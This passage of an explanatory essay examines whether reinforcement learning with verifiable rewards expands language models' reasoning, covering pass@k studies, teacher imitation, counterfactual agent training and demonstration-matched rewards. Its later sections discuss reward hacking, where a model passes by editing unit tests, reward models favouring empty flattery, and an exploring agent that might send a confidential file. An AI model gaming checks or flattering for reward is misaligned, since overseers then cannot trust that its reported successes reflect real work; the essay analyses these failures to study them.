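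They define a model's *empirical support* as the questions it answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts, here between 1,024 and 16,384. The second ProRL model correctly answered 48 questions that the starting model never did, but failed every attempt at 175 that the starting model had answered. On a hard graph-coloring task, its accuracy with one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

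Luck alone would move some questions in both directions, but it wouldn't produce such an uneven split. The raw counts exaggerate the imbalance, though, because the starting model had solved 2,563 questions and failed only 841, leaving far more to lose than to gain. After training, the model failed 6.8% of the questions it had solved before and solved 5.7% of those it had failed, which is consistent with forgetting and discovery happening at similar rates.

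Results from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) support that reading. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, they followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

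They argue that this happens because most updates go to problems the model can already solve. A problem it solves once in eight tries has a pass@256 of practically 100%, so further training on it can only narrow the range of answers. When they updated the model only on problems with no successes, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests. The model could still learn what to avoid on these problems because their version gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. A refined version matched or beat the starting model's pass@256 on all four tests. The gains were at most 0.4 points on three of them and ten points on AIME 2025, or three problems out of 30.

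*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems at the edge of the model's ability, where training can settle on a common wrong approach before the model samples a rare correct one. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points with one attempt per problem but lost 3.4 points with 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which answers the model gives but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

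Imitating a teacher can extend the range of problems a model can solve when reinforcement learning alone doesn't. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of training, each with teacher solutions to just 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, followed by GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

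This seems to conflict with POPE, where cloning was harmful. The kind of solution probably explains the difference. Cai and colleagues' teacher wrote out its reflections and alternative approaches, much as reasoning models do, whereas the human solutions in POPE were in a style that the model never used.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a search agent on questions whose second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the starting model solved 77, a model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and one trained to imitate expert searches solved 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved five questions the starting model missed and missed one the starting model solved, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. The evidence that it beats the imitator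 is stronger, since it solved nine questions the imitator missed and missed one the imitator solved.

*KARL* (2026) reports that a trained knowledge agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with sixteen. That could still be a gain in reliability. For example, a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen, and raising its success rate to 50% would give it a 75% chance in two.

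### Proofs that nobody had written

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of several famous open problems AI solved that fall. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The system had no human solution to copy, so whatever keeps a trained model near its starting point did not limit it to what people had already done.

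The proof doesn't settle the dispute about training, because the ability could have come from pretraining, reinforcement learning, a long search while solving the problem, or all of these. But it does show that the pass@k results are weak evidence about originality. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and the starting model finds each next step one time in ten. It would complete the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises the rate to nine in ten, the model completes the proof 12% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already find, yet the starting model would in practice never have produced the full proof.

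The small models in the pass@k studies mostly answered short questions that they could already solve some of the time, which leaves less room for this effect. I therefore think these studies are good evidence that ordinary training loses rare solutions, but weak evidence that there is a limit to what it can discover.

### Agents that try alternatives

Language agents often work on tasks where no program can check the result, so some methods train them on the consequences of their actions. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) starts from expert demonstrations and has the agent try other actions in the same situations. It uses the results in two ways in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks.

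In *implicit world modeling*, the agent takes the expert's action and three randomly chosen alternatives in each situation, then trains to predict what the environment shows next. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) describes this as a way to learn how the environment works. In *self-reflection*, the model proposes up to three alternatives and is prompted to explain why the expert's action was preferable. These explanations are then used as training data.

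Flawed demonstrations are a bigger problem for self-reflection than for world modeling. World modeling needs the expert only to reach useful situations, and the agent can learn to predict the result of a mistake like that of any other action. Self-reflection assumes that the expert was right. If an employee closed a complaint without reading it, the agent would have to explain why that was better than reading it, and would learn both the mistake and a justification for it.

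*Counterfactual Distillation* trains on feedback from the environment instead of relying on experts. For comparison, its version of world modeling used situations from the model's own attempts. This avoids copying expert mistakes but limits practice to situations the model can already reach.

Trying alternative actions does little harm in a simulator, but in a real email account, one of three random actions might send a confidential file. The agent would learn the consequence only after the harm was done, and predicting it accurately doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to avoid it.

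### Matching a demonstration's reward

To guard against errors in a learned reward model, *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the demonstration's reward as a level to match. In a simple form, the model minimizes

[r(y) − r(y_D)]²,

where y is its answer and y_D is the demonstration for the same prompt. Suppose a human summary scores 6, a dull one 4 and one full of empty praise 9. Maximizing the reward favors the empty praise. Under the matching objective, its penalty is 9, the dull summary's is 4, and any summary that scores 6 has none.

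Because the model is free to write differently from the person, this objective is closer to an acceptability standard than to cloning. Unlike MinSubFI, however, it penalizes a learner for beating the demonstrator. It gives up real improvements to avoid false ones, which is sensible only if the reward is unreliable at high scores. Equal scores also don't guarantee equal quality, because a little flattery can offset a missing fact in a summary's score.

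When rewards are checkable, there is nothing to calibrate, because a correct demonstration gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Matching a correct demonstration's reward is the same as maximizing the reward, and matching a wrong one's would train the model to fail.

### Right answers by the wrong means

Hints and teacher solutions change which successful method a model finds first. In the earlier test-editing example, suppose that showing the model the first lines of a human solution raises honest successes from 1 to 200 per 1,000 attempts, while successes from test editing stay at 10. The share of successful attempts that edit the tests then falls from 91% to about 5%.

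That is a large improvement, but nothing forbids editing the tests. Solving the problem and editing the tests both still earn a reward of 1, and half of POPE's practice is done without the hint. If editing the tests becomes more reliable than solving the problem, further training will favor it again. LUFFY's pull toward the teacher also fades once the learner succeeds, even if it succeeds by editing the tests.

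This gap is easy to miss in mathematics because a proof checker can supply both the goal and the limit. The Unique Games proof has a version for Lean, a proof checker that accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic. A system can then explore proofs that look nothing like human ones, since any proof that passes is valid. Unit tests are a weaker limit because they check what the code does in a few cases, not how it came to pass the tests. For an agent with access to email and customer accounts, someone has to specify separately what it may do to get a good result.
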